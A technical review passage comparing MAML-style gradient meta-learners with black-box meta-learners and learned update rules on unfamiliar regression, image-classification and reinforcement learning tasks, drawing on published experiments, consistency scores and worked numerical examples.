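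The Bayesian argument also applies to MAML with a fixed number of steps, because it depends only on the outer loss that the learner minimises, not on how the learner computes its prediction. By Finn and Levine's universality theorem, a deep enough MAML network can approximate the posterior mean in the example. If the outer loop found the best starting weights for such a network, MAML would also output 1 when the slope is 3.

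A fixed number of steps can still extrapolate well. If the outer loop also learned the step size, as Meta-SGD does, it would learn a value close to 1 in the example, and a single step from 0 would land almost exactly on the average label, whatever the slope. But this depends on every input being 1, since at $x=2$ a step size of 1 multiplies the error by −3.

The more dependable advantage of a gradient inner loop is that an engineer can run it for more steps than it was trained with. Finn and Levine found that a MAML model trained with five steps on sine curves kept improving after the fifth, especially on curves outside the training distribution. Finn expects that a consistent learner will not do much worse than training from scratch unless its prior knowledge is completely wrong, and will probably do better if that knowledge is roughly right. This expectation goes well beyond the definition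 of consistency, which concerns only behavior in the limit.

Each extra step weakens the influence of the starting weights. That influence is the whole benefit of meta-learning on a familiar task with a few noisy labels, but it accounts for almost all of the error on the task of slope 3. One way to decide when to stop is to hold back a few of the task's examples and continue while the error on them falls. The same check would reveal the black-box learner's error of 2 but would not reduce it.

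### Real black-box learners are not exactly Bayesian

The Bayesian argument proves failure only for a learner that still computes the posterior mean on the unfamiliar task. According to Mikulik and colleagues, a network reaches the Bayesian solution only if it can represent that solution and training converges to it. They warn that one or both conditions may fail in more complicated settings. Their own tasks were simple enough to have known solutions, and they compared the networks with the optimal learners on tasks from the training distribution.

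Wakayama and Suzuki measure how far a model is from optimal with what they call the Bayes gap, the average squared difference between its predictions and the posterior mean. They prove that for a simplified transformer this gap shrinks as the number and length of the training prompts grow, and they saw the same trend in experiments with a more standard transformer. But this average is also taken over prompts from the training distribution. They also prove that the gap changes only moderately if the test inputs come from a somewhat different distribution, provided the tasks stay the same. In the example, that result would cover new values of $x$ but not a slope of 3.

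As with the sine curves, training error hardly constrains what the network does outside the training range. No training slope exceeds 1, so a label near 3 could appear in training only with noise of at least 20 standard deviations, which never happens in practice. Returning the average label is also nearly optimal in training. With five examples per task, its mean squared error in the slope is only about 4% higher than that of the posterior mean, because the two differ noticeably only when the average is near or beyond −1 or 1. At slope 3, the average is typically within 0.05 of the true slope, while the posterior mean is off by 2. A network that stopped slightly short of the optimum could therefore extrapolate far better than one that reached it, and some transformers do beat the Bayesian solution outside their training distribution.

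The Bayesian learner's failure also depends on the sharp edge of the training range. If the training slopes came from a bell curve centred on 0, with the same standard deviation as before, a slope of 3 or more would turn up about once in ten million tasks, so a training run of a million tasks would probably contain none. Yet after five labels that average 3, the posterior mean would be 2.98. Slope 3 is out of distribution in both cases, since it has zero probability under the original range and negligible probability under the bell curve, but the exact Bayesian solution fails only with the original range.

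None of this guarantees that a real black-box learner will do better than the Bayesian one. Where training supplied no data, the black-box learner's answer depends on how the network happens to generalise, and could as easily be worse than 1 as better. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about combinations of input and memory state that never occurred in training, which become common once a sequence is longer than those used in training. They list as an open problem how to design training tasks that lead to good performance outside the distribution, and they knew of no adequate formal language for describing task structure.

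## How did the two compare on unfamiliar regression and image tasks?

The claim that MAML extrapolates better than black-box meta-learners goes back to experiments that Finn and Levine published alongside their universality proof. They compared MAML with SNAIL and MetaNet, both state of the art in 2017. In MetaNet, by Munkhdalai and Yu, one network generates extra weights for another from the gradients on a new task's examples.

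### Taller curves and slanted characters

For the regression test, the learners trained on the five-point sine-curve tasks, with amplitudes up to 5 and phases up to $\pi$. Finn and Levine then tested them on amplitudes from 5 to 10 and, separately, on phases from $\pi$ to $2\pi$. Each image task had five Omniglot characters with one labelled drawing of each, and the learner had to classify new drawings of the same five. To make these tasks unfamiliar, Finn and Levine slanted or rescaled the drawings by varying amounts.

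The three methods did about equally well on tasks from the training distribution, but outside it MAML did better on both regression and image tasks. This agreement is informative because the tasks changed in different ways. Making a curve taller changes the relation between inputs and outputs, while slanting a character creates a new kind of input but still leaves the task of matching drawings of the same character.

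The gain from extra gradient steps on unfamiliar sine curves came from computation alone, since every step reused the same five points. For comparison, Finn and Levine fine-tuned a network trained with a description of each task, such as the curve's amplitude and phase. That network easily overfitted on unfamiliar curves.

On Omniglot, a MAML model trained with five gradient steps neither gained nor lost test accuracy when it took 100 steps on tasks with 20 characters and one example of each. A network with random starting weights reached about the same accuracy on those 20 examples but failed badly on new drawings. The result was similar for a MAML model trained with a single step on five characters. This is useful because nobody knows in advance how many steps an unfamiliar task needs, and starting weights that resist overfitting make it much less risky to run too many.

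### How much the comparison can support

The experiments were small, and Finn and Levine reported the results as curves without tables, so the exact size of MAML's advantage is hard to determine. Both had helped invent MAML, though they used code from SNAIL's developers. For Omniglot, they kept each method's default architecture and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). Developers normally choose these defaults for accuracy on familiar tasks. Different settings could leave SNAIL's accuracy on those tasks unchanged but alter its extrapolation a lot.

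The error bars also leave out variation between training runs. Finn and Levine tested MAML and SNAIL on 1,200 tasks and MetaNet on 600, and computed 95% confidence intervals from those trials, so the intervals only account for which tasks were sampled. Two copies of SNAIL trained from different random weights could make similar predictions on familiar curves but different ones at amplitude 8.

The choice of comparison methods also limits the conclusion. Finn and Levine call both methods recurrent meta-learners, but neither is a plain recurrent network like the one in RL². SNAIL's attention makes it an early relative of the transformer, but the version used for sine curves was tiny, with eight convolutional layers of 16 channels each and attention over vectors of length 8. The experiments are reasonable evidence that MAML extrapolated better than these two methods under modest shifts, but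 weak evidence about black-box learners in general.

### A plain recurrent network against MAML

In *Are LSTMs Good Few-Shot Learners?*, Huisman, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its memory keeps, adds and discards. The network processed a task's labelled examples one at a time, then made predictions with its weights fixed. It beat MAML on a standard sine-curve benchmark, which surprised the researchers, but did worse than MAML on image classification.

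They suspected two causes. An LSTM reads examples in order, although the order of a training set carries no information, so it has to learn to ignore it. MAML doesn't have this problem because it averages the gradients from all the examples. Huisman and colleagues gave the LSTM a similar property by having it process every example from the same memory state and then averaging the results:

$$s_{t+1}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} m(x'_i,\,s_t)$$

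- $s_t$ is the memory after $t$ passes through the training set.
- $x'_i$ is example $i$ together with its label, and $M$ is the number of examples.
- $m$ is the LSTM's ordinary update.

The other suspected cause is that one hidden state has to both describe the image and carry out the learning. A good description may need only a simple network, but a good learning procedure may need several layers, and the extra layers can make the description overfit. In the new method, OP-LSTM, a base network classifies the images, and a separate LSTM changes that network's weights using its predictions and the correct labels. The LSTM receives no hand-computed gradients, but each weight change is an outer product of two vectors, the same form as a weight matrix's gradient for one example. OP-LSTM can therefore learn to imitate MAML's changes to the weight matrices, or to make different ones.

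When the test images came from a different dataset than the training images, OP-LSTM beat its competitors by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. These included MAML, prototypical networks, which assign an image to the class whose average features are closest, and a version of MAML with extra learned layers that reshape its gradients. This was a case in which a learned update did slightly better than ordinary gradient descent on unfamiliar images, though OP-LSTM is a hybrid that also learns starting weights for its base network.

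The search for this report found no direct comparison from 2024 to 2026 between MAML-type learners and transformers on few-shot image tasks, although a more thorough search might find one. Such a comparison would be important because transformers are now the most widely used black-box learners, and the black-box learners in Finn and Levine's tests were very small.

### What MAML changes when it adapts

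The argument for a gradient inner loop assumes that the inner loop contributes much to solving a new task. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* on miniImageNet, a benchmark of colour photographs in 100 classes. Their network had four convolutional layers, which turn an image into features, and a final layer that uses the features to choose among five classes. The final layer has to adapt because its first output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. The convolutional layers might already compute all the features a new task requires without adapting.

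"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" reports that when MAML was trained in the usual way, freezing all four convolutional layers during adaptation hardly affected its accuracy. The paper also describes two variants. ANIL ("almost no inner loop") adapts only the last layer, during meta-training as well as at test time. NIL ("no inner loop") removes the last layer at test time and takes no gradient steps on the new task. It classifies a new image by weighting the label of each labelled example according to how similar that example's features are to the image's.

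| What adapts to the new task | Accuracy, 1 example per class | Accuracy, 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Last layer only, after normal MAML training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Last layer only, in training too (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Nothing (NIL) | 48.0% | 62.2% |

Guessing would give 20%. Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's activations before and after adaptation on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5, a pattern already present a third of the way through training. They concluded that MAML succeeds on these benchmarks mainly through feature reuse, in which the outer loop learns good features and the inner loop barely changes them.

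Meta-training still mattered a great deal because it produced those features. With one example per class and NIL's similarity rule, features from MAML training gave 48.4% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for features from an ordinary classifier trained on all the training classes and 32.9% for features from an untrained random network.

Raghu and colleagues think many black-box learners also rely on feature reuse. Their evidence includes published results for Matching Networks, which classify by comparing features. With one example per class on miniImageNet, these networks scored 41.2% when they processed a task's examples separately and 44.2% when they processed them jointly, so that the whole task could affect each example's features. If both kinds of meta-learner get most of their accuracy from features learned in the outer loop, a tie between them on familiar images is weak evidence about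 their inner loops.

### How far the last layer can reach

A learner that changes only its last layer can produce only combinations of its existing features, but that can be enough for the sine-curve tests. Suppose the earlier layers compute $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. The last layer then has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and can produce a curve $a\sin x+b\cos x$ of any amplitude and phase. In Finn and Levine's training range, $a$ averages 0 and $b$ averages about 1.6, so those are the best starting values if every step shrinks the remaining gap to the target weights by the same proportion. Suppose also that five steps remove 90% of the gap.

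| New curve | Correct $b$ | Gap at the start | Gap after 5 steps | Gap after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude 3, phase $\pi/2$ (familiar) | 3 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Amplitude 8, phase $\pi/2$ | 8 | 6.4 | 0.64 | 0.064 |
| Amplitude 3, phase $3\pi/2$ | −3 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.046 |

The unfamiliar curves are further from the starting weights, so the sixth to tenth steps help them more. Finn and Levine saw the same pattern, although nobody has shown that their network computed these features. In the example, the error also grows only in proportion to the gap, and extra steps reduce the error.

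The sine curve closest to a square wave of the same frequency misses about 19% of the wave's average squared height, and more steps on the last layer cannot reduce that error. The earlier layers would have to learn new features. MAML can update those layers, but its outer loop may have produced starting weights from which they barely change. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that the gradients for MAML's feature layers nearly vanish on few-shot image benchmarks. It also reports that BOIL, a variant that adapts the feature layers and keeps the last layer fixed, beats both MAML and ANIL when the test images come from a different dataset. This suggests that reusing features can hurt MAML's performance on unfamiliar tasks.

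The freezing experiments don't establish how MAML itself behaves on such tasks. Raghu and colleagues ran them on benchmarks where the training and test classes come from the same collection of images, and they left more varied datasets to later work. The features may have changed little there because they were already good enough. On slanted characters, the loss might cause larger changes in the early layers.

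### When ordinary fine-tuning does better

If performance on new tasks depends mostly on good features, meta-training may not be the best way to learn them. The usual alternative is to train an ordinary classifier on all the training classes, then replace its last layer with random weights and train only that layer on the new task's examples. Training on all tasks at once works poorly for sine curves because the same input has a different correct output on every curve, so the network learns an average. Image classes don't conflict this way because a photograph of a dog has the same label throughout training.

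In *Understanding transfer learning and gradient-based meta-learning techniques*, Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023) set out to explain an earlier finding. Chen and colleagues had found that MAML often beat fine-tuning when the network was shallow and the test tasks resembled the training tasks, but that the gap narrowed with deeper networks or less similar images, and fine-tuning sometimes did better. Huisman and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a version of MAML that omits second derivatives, and with Reptile, a related method that adapts to one task and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the adapted ones.

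Huisman and colleagues' explanation starts from what each method minimises. Fine-tuning's first stage minimises the error before any adaptation, MAML minimises only the error after adaptation, and Reptile minimises the error at every step along the way. They illustrated the difference with a single adjustable number $x$ and two tasks. The first task's loss is lowest at $x=5$, and the second's is lowest at $x=100$ but almost flat below 50. Fine-tuning settled near 5, where the second task's loss barely changes with $x$. MAML, allowed 25 steps, settled at about 85, where the first task's loss is high but from which it could reach both minima. With only five steps, MAML's final value of $x$ depended on its starting value.

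MAML's training doesn't penalize the initial error, which helps on tasks like those in training. Huisman and colleagues suspected that this also produces narrower features, which would hurt on other tasks. To test this, they trained on either miniImageNet or CUB, a dataset of about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, and tested on both. They used three networks of different depths, with five runs of each. They also measured how broad the learned features were by freezing them and training a new last layer to distinguish all the test classes at once. Fine-tuning produced the broadest features in every setting.

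The table shows how accurate the three methods were with five classes and one example of each and, for two of them, how closely the breadth of the features tracked that accuracy. The accuracy ranges are approximate because *Understanding deep meta-learning* (Huisman, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, plots the runs without listing their values.

| Training → test images | Accuracy, all methods and networks | Correlation for fine-tuning | Correlation for MAML |
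|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet → miniImageNet | 36–50% | 0.82 | −0.77 |
| miniImageNet → CUB | 30–46% | 0.71 | −0.85 |
| CUB → CUB | 40–60% | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| CUB → miniImageNet | 26–38% | 0.28 | 0.90 |

Every method was less accurate on the unfamiliar dataset. On the same test images, the lowest and highest accuracies were both roughly 10 to 14 points lower when the methods were trained on the other dataset. Huisman and colleagues concluded that MAML and Reptile specialise in their training distribution and may fail outside it, whereas fine-tuning can rely on more diverse features.

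The correlations only partly support that explanation. When training used miniImageNet and testing used CUB, broader features correlated with higher accuracy for fine-tuning but lower accuracy for MAML. When the datasets were swapped, broader features correlated with higher accuracy for MAML, while the correlation for fine-tuning was too weak to distinguish from chance. Each correlation comes from 15 runs of only three networks, and Huisman and colleagues urge great caution in interpreting them. They found no general correlation across the three methods. With the shallowest network, MAML was the most accurate method in every setting, including both cross-dataset tests. The evidence against MAML outside its training distribution therefore applies mainly to deeper networks, and much of it comes from earlier results by Chen and colleagues.

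Huisman and colleagues give firmer evidence of specialisation in two experiments on familiar images. In one, they varied the number of examples per class during meta-training but always tested with one example per class. MAML was less accurate when meta-trained with more examples per class, apparently because it no longer had to learn starting weights that resist overfitting to very little data. So MAML, like black-box learners, is sensitive to a change in the number of examples.

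In the other experiment, they replaced MAML's learned last layer with random weights just before adaptation. Accuracy dropped. Further updates recovered some of it, but a gap remained even after 400. By then the gradients were close to zero with either starting layer, so gradient descent had converged, but to different solutions. With one example per class, many solutions fit equally well, so the starting weights still affected accuracy after convergence.

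These results do not directly favour black-box learners, because Huisman and colleagues did not include one. Fine-tuning also adapts by explicit gradient descent, and differs from MAML mainly in how it learns its features and which layers it then adjusts. Where it beats MAML on unfamiliar images, this is probably because of the meta-training that produced MAML's starting weights, not the use of gradient steps.

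## How did they compare in reinforcement learning?

Unlike the learners in the regression and image tests, which are given their examples, a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data by acting. The behavior it learned in meta-training therefore affects both which data it sees and what it learns from them. Xiong and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in this setting. They asked whether consistency, which is defined for unlimited data, predicts performance when data are limited.

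The reinforcement learning experiments compared MAML, with policy gradients as its inner loop, against RL² and VariBAD. Like RL², VariBAD uses a recurrent network, but it has two parts. One learns to predict how the environment behaves and summarises the agent's experience as a belief about the task. The other is a policy that uses this belief to choose actions. Both parts keep their weights fixed on a new task, so VariBAD is also a black-box meta-learner.

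### Measuring against training from scratch

The three methods use different networks and training algorithms, so Xiong and colleagues compared each one with its own untrained network. Their consistency score is

$$c_{\text{score}}=\frac{R_{\text{adapted}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

- $R_{\text{adapted}}$ is the return (the total reward in an episode) of the meta-trained agent after it has adapted to the new task.
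- $R_{\text{untrained}}$ is the return of the same network with random weights.
- $R_{\text{scratch}}$ is the return of that random network after ordinary training on the new task alone, for a fixed number of time steps.

If the untrained network gets −100, training from scratch brings it to −10, and the adapted agent gets −28, the score is 72/90, or 0.80. A score of 0 means the adapted agent is no better than the untrained network, and a negative score means it is worse.

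A score of 1 means only that the agent did as well as it would have without meta-training. To see whether meta-training saved any time, Xiong and colleagues also calculated a consistency rate. This is the number of time steps that training from scratch takes to reach its best return, divided by the number that the meta-trained agent takes to reach its own best. A rate of 2 means the meta-trained agent was twice as fast, and a rate below 1 means meta-training slowed it down. The rate is misleading by itself, because an agent that immediately converges on a poor solution gets a very high rate.

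They used five groups of tasks:

- **Dense navigation.** The agent starts at the centre of a circle of radius 1 and has to reach an unknown goal on the edge. At every step, its reward is minus its distance from the goal. The training goals all lie in one quarter of the circle and the test goals in another.
- **Sparse navigation.** The layout is the same, but the reward is zero unless the agent is close to the goal.
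- **Cheetah velocity.** A simulated running robot has to match a target speed. There are six speed ranges between −3 and 3, where negative speeds mean running backwards, and the agent trains on one range and adapts to another.
- **Cheetah velocity to direction.** After training on target speeds, the robot has to run as far as possible, forwards or backwards.
- **Cheetah and ant.** The agent trains on one robot's body and adapts to a different one, with other observations, actions and physics.

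The table shows the average scores on unfamiliar tasks, over three training runs.

| Method | Dense navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah velocity | Velocity to direction | Cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| RL² with gradient updates | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
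| VariBAD with gradient updates | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With fixed weights, the black-box agents failed almost completely, while MAML came close to training from scratch everywhere except in sparse navigation. An agent can score below zero by walking towards where the goals were in training. An untrained agent that stays near the centre is about 1 away from the goal, so its return over 100 steps is about −100. An agent that trained on goals to the left and still walks left when the goal is on the right ends up 2 away and gets about −200. If training from scratch reaches −10, that is a score of −1.1. The same behaviour scores about −0.5 when the goal is in a neighbouring quarter, so an agent that always did this would average about −0.7. RL² scored −0.49, which suggests that it often did something similar.

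Distance from the training tasks mattered for all the methods. In the cheetah velocity tasks, the fixed-weight agents could partly handle small changes in target speed. For agents that adapted by gradient descent, Xiong and colleagues found that, as a rough rule, meta-training at speed $a$ saved time at speed $b$ if $b$ was closer to $a$ than to 0. For example, meta-training around 1.5 saved time at 2.5, but meta-training around −0.5 generally did not save time at 0.5.

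### No reward, so no gradient

MAML scored zero in sparse navigation because the agent searched only in the direction of its training goals. It found no reward there, so it had no gradient to follow. Xiong and colleagues found that the gradients of all its weights stayed at zero throughout the five million time steps, or about 50,000 episodes, that they allowed for adaptation. In dense navigation, an agent that sets off in the wrong direction still learns something, because its reward falls with every step away from the goal.

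Random starting weights would probably have worked better, since an agent that wanders in every direction sometimes finds the goal. MAML's outer loop had removed this wandering because it wasted time on the training tasks. This is a serious weakness in the case for a gradient inner loop, because an agent most needs to explore when its task is unfamiliar, and learned starting weights can prevent that.

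Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) report in *METTA* that a transformer can get stuck in a similar way. They tested agents in a small maze with a reward only at the goal. One transformer agent, TrMRL, covered about a third of the maze and visited exactly the same places from one episode to the next.

### Gradient updates for the black-box agents

Xiong and colleagues then let RL² and VariBAD keep training on the new task, updating all their weights by gradient descent. VariBAD's score rose from −0.20 to 0.91 in dense navigation and from −0.05 to 0.99 in cheetah velocity, so it matched or beat MAML on both. RL²'s scores rose to 0.52 and 0.78. Both methods stayed clearly behind MAML only when moving between cheetah and ant.

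The updates also helped in sparse navigation, where MAML had failed. With fixed weights, a VariBAD agent trained on goals to the left kept following the same path to the left. Once the updates began, it wandered at random and sometimes ended up on the right, even though it had not yet received any reward. Xiong and colleagues think this happened because VariBAD learns more than the policy. Its predictor kept adjusting to what the agent saw, and its critic, a network that estimates future reward, kept correcting its estimates, and both changes altered the agent's behaviour. The exploration was accidental, however, and the average score was only 0.29.

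In dense navigation, the updated black-box agents mostly had consistency rates below 1, meaning they learned more slowly than they would have from random weights. MAML learned faster than they did, but it was still slower than training from scratch on some tasks.

Gradient updates temporarily made VariBAD worse on some familiar tasks, especially in sparse navigation, so someone has to decide when a task is unfamiliar enough to need them. Xiong and colleagues suggest finding a way to detect unfamiliar tasks automatically, or making the updates stable enough to leave on all the time.

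They also tried continuing meta-training on many tasks from the new region before testing on others from it. The baseline was an agent meta-trained from scratch in the new region. In dense navigation, VariBAD scored 0.99, RL² 0.84 and MAML 0.70. In cheetah velocity, they scored 1.05, 0.98 and 0.80 respectively. RL² did much better than it had with updates on a single task, perhaps because more varied experience trains its recurrent network to recognise tasks instead of overfitting to one.

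### A lopsided comparison

The most obvious problem is that the agents had unequal budgets. The fixed-weight agents adapted over a few episodes, as their designers intended, whereas MAML had two million time steps in dense navigation, or about 20,000 episodes. At ten episodes per gradient step, the batch size of its inner loop in meta-training, this allows about 2,000 gradient steps. MAML therefore had far more data $K$ and far more steps $n$ in the error $E(d,K,n)$. Its score of 0.80 is good evidence that it can recover on unfamiliar tasks, but not of how well it performs after the handful of gradient steps for which it was trained.

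The scores also don't show which method solves a task best. If training from scratch reaches a return of 50 with MAML's network and 100 with VariBAD's, and untrained networks get 0, then MAML at 0.99 earns about half as much reward as VariBAD at 0.99. Xiong and colleagues warn against comparing raw returns for the same reason. They also ran each setting only three times. Because meta-training was sometimes unstable, especially for RL², they used each agent's best version from meta-training instead of its last.

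Two published abstracts of the paper contain different conclusions about these results. Both describe consistency as desirable, but one stresses that inconsistent methods can easily gain the same benefits, while the other describes consistency as "not as advantageous in practice as often assumed". The second wording fits the numbers better, because VariBAD recovered about as well as MAML on most tasks once its weights could change. The consistency of a method's original inner loop therefore matters mainly to someone who will not update the weights in any other way.

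### Ordinary pretraining as a rival

If an agent's performance on a new task comes mostly from gradient updates on that task, meta-training may be unnecessary. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training one agent on many tasks at once and then fine-tuning it on a new one. They compared it with the gradient-based meta-learner Reptile and with two others, RL² and PEARL. PEARL encodes recent experience into a summary of the task and keeps its weights fixed. The researchers argued that most earlier tests had used variations of a single task, such as running forwards or backwards, so they chose three sets of more varied tasks with camera or screen images as input.

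The easiest set was CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on up to 10,000 levels and then had two million time steps on each of 20 new ones. Fine-tuning did best, Reptile improved less, and RL² did not improve. RL² had as many time steps as the agents that used gradient descent, so this test avoids the unequal budgets of Xiong and colleagues' comparison. It still isn't perfectly fair, because two million steps is a very long time for a recurrent network to run without an update.

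The next set of tasks was RLBench, in which a simulated robot arm does jobs such as lifting blocks. Each agent trained on ten jobs and then had to learn an eleventh. Fine-tuning and Reptile did about equally well, and without demonstrations of the new job, both did significantly better than training from scratch. PEARL started at the same level but hardly improved. Mandi and colleagues suspect that the training jobs looked so different from one another that PEARL could recognise each one from a single image, so it never had to learn to use its summary of past experience.

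On Atari, the agents trained on up to ten games and had 100,000 time steps on each new one. PEARL again failed to adapt. Here, however, training from scratch was competitive with every kind of pretraining. The games may have too little in common for earlier experience to help, or ten games may be too few. Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that RLBench and Atari offered few training tasks.

Overall, the fixed-weight methods barely adapted to new tasks, which matches Xiong and colleagues' results. Reptile adapted, but never clearly better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning. As with images, the advantage seems to come more from gradient descent at test time than from meta-training for it. RL² was tested only in CoinRun, though, because its training algorithm didn't suit the other two sets.

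### Adapting a model instead of a policy

A method called MIER avoids much of the weakness of policy gradients. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, apply MAML to a model that predicts the next state and the reward. This is supervised learning, so every time step supplies a correct answer, even if the reward is zero. The policy receives a short list of numbers, the context $\phi$, that describes the task. On a new task, the inner loop changes this context by

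$$\phi_{\mathcal{T}}=\phi-\alpha\nabla_{\phi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat p(s',r\mid s,a;\theta,\phi)\big],$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gave to the next state $s'$ and reward $r$ that actually followed action $a$ in state $s$. The expectation is an average over the data from the new task.

Adapting the model is not enough to make MIER consistent. The model may describe an unfamiliar task correctly, but the policy was not trained on such a context and may respond badly to it. MIER therefore takes stored experience from the training tasks and uses the adapted model to predict what would have happened in the same states under the new task. It then trains the policy on these predicted transitions by ordinary reinforcement learning. This requires little new data. The tests below used one or two episodes for adaptation.

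Mendonca and colleagues tested MIER on a cheetah that trained at speeds from 0 to 1.5 metres per second and then had to run at 2.5 to 3, and on an ant that trained on three quarters of all directions and then had to walk in the remaining quarter. They also reversed the controls of a joint that had always worked normally in training. MIER beat MAML and PEARL in all these tests. All of the methods got worse as the speeds and directions moved away from the training range, but MIER kept its lead.

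These results don't show that MAML extrapolates badly, because every method had the same amount of meta-training (1.5 million time steps in most tests) and policy-gradient methods like MAML need far more. Xiong and colleagues gave MAML 10 million time steps on their cheetah-speed tasks. The tests on unfamiliar tasks did not include RL², and MIER was not tested on tasks with sparse rewards. A better model can't reveal a hidden goal if the agent never goes near it, although it could record where the goal is not.

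### Recent head-to-head tests

Newer comparisons mostly use Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. In its ML10 version, agents train on ten kinds of task and then face five new kinds, while in ML45 they train on 45 and face five new ones. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) ran MAML and RL² on both versions, with ten runs each, and tested the agents after ten episodes of adaptation. They found no statistical difference between the two methods on the benchmark's current reward function. Ten runs could miss a small difference, but this is a fairer test of quick adaptation than Xiong and colleagues' comparison, and MAML showed no advantage in it. The two results are compatible because MAML had thousands of episodes to adapt in Xiong and colleagues' comparison and ten in this one.

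Meta-World's developers replaced its original reward functions without clearly marking the change, and some papers then compared scores from different versions. McLean and colleagues found that the change in rewards could greatly alter the results of multi-task methods, so older rankings on the benchmark are somewhat suspect.

Najar and colleagues compared more methods, including MAML, RL², PEARL, VariBAD and three transformer agents. Their own agent, METTA, uses a small neural network as its memory and updates the network's weights by gradient descent during each episode. These updates minimize the error in predicting one learned version of the agent's input from another, rather than maximize reward. On the new kinds of job in ML10 and ML45, METTA succeeded more than half the time and led the other methods by up to about 40 percentage points. All the methods had the same amount of experience,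 but METTA's competitors ran with default settings, which may not suit that amount.

Another experiment by Najar and colleagues suggests that gradient updates at test time don't explain the lead. When they switched the updates off, METTA did about as well as before on ML10's new tasks. They explain that the agent can see the goal in ML10 and only has to work out which kind of task it faces. Switching the updates off did cause a large drop in performance in the maze and in a pushing task with a hidden goal. But those tests used new positions in a familiar kind of task, so the updates mattered most where the tasks were more familiar.

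The evidence against agents with fixed weights also comes mainly from older kinds of agent. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) says that methods like PEARL and VariBAD often struggle outside their training distribution. But *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the limited extrapolation of early black-box agents with strong results from later ones. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) report that some pretrained agents can solve a wide range of out-of-distribution tasks without changing their weights. Xiong and colleagues' agents trained on one quarter of a circle or one narrow range of speeds, so their training did little to encourage a procedure that works elsewhere.

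## What happens when the update rule itself is learned?

A learned update rule, such as the one in Meta-LSTM, is a trained function that turns gradients into weight changes, which places it between MAML and a recurrent learner. One inner step of each looks like this:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{MAML:}\quad & \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\\
\text{Learned update rule:}\quad & \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-f\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t),\,m_t;\ \phi\big)\\
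\text{Recurrent learner:}\quad & h_{t+1}=r\big(h_t,\,x_t,\,y_t;\ \phi\big)
\end{aligned}$$

- $\theta_t$ is the learner's weights after $t$ steps, and $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$ is the gradient of the loss on the new task.
- $f$ is the learned rule, a network that outputs the weight change. Its memory $m_t$ often holds running averages of earlier gradients.
- $r$ is a recurrent network, $h_t$ is its hidden state, and $(x_t,y_t)$ is the next example.
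- $\phi$ is whatever the outer loop trained, and it stays fixed on the new task.

MAML's step goes downhill because it follows the negative gradient. If a learner subtracts a small step $u$ from its weights, the loss changes by about $-\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot u$. MAML's step is $u=\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}$, so the change is about $-\alpha\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2$, which is never positive. A learned rule can output any $u$, including one that increases the loss, and the outer loop penalizes such steps only when they hurt performance on the training tasks.

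This example uses the lines through the origin again, with training slopes from −1 to 1, every input at 1 and no noise. The learner starts at a slope of 0 and at each step subtracts $f(g)=g-g^3/6$, a rule learned in the outer loop, where $g$ is the gradient of half the squared error. Each step turns an error of $e$ into an error of $e^3/6$.

| True slope | Error at the start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
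|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (edge of training range) | 1 | 0.17 | 0.0008 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 15.2 | 584 |

The learned rule performs very well in training and still works at a slope of 2. At a slope of 3, its first step moves the learner in the wrong direction, to −1.5, even though the gradient it received was correct. Taking more steps, which helped MAML on unfamiliar sine curves, makes the result worse here.

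In practice, learned update rules can also fail when they run for longer than they did in training. Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, trained a recurrent network to optimise a small image classifier over runs of 100 steps. The learned optimiser beat gradient descent at first, but the loss began to climb after about 1,000 steps, even with the same dataset and the same kind of classifier as in meta-training. The optimiser also typically raised the loss considerably in its first few steps before lowering it. Vítků and colleagues think it was sampling the loss around its starting point, and found that it needed this stage to work.

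### Learned losses and optimisers for reinforcement learning

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, tested how well learned rules carry over to new environments. They took four learned replacements for parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm:

- **LPO** (learned policy optimisation) changes the loss in PPO, a standard hand-written algorithm. PPO's loss encourages the agent to make good actions more likely, with a penalty if the new policy moves too far from the old one. LPO learns the penalty.
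- **LPG** (learned policy gradient), from Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, uses a recurrent network to learn much more of the update.
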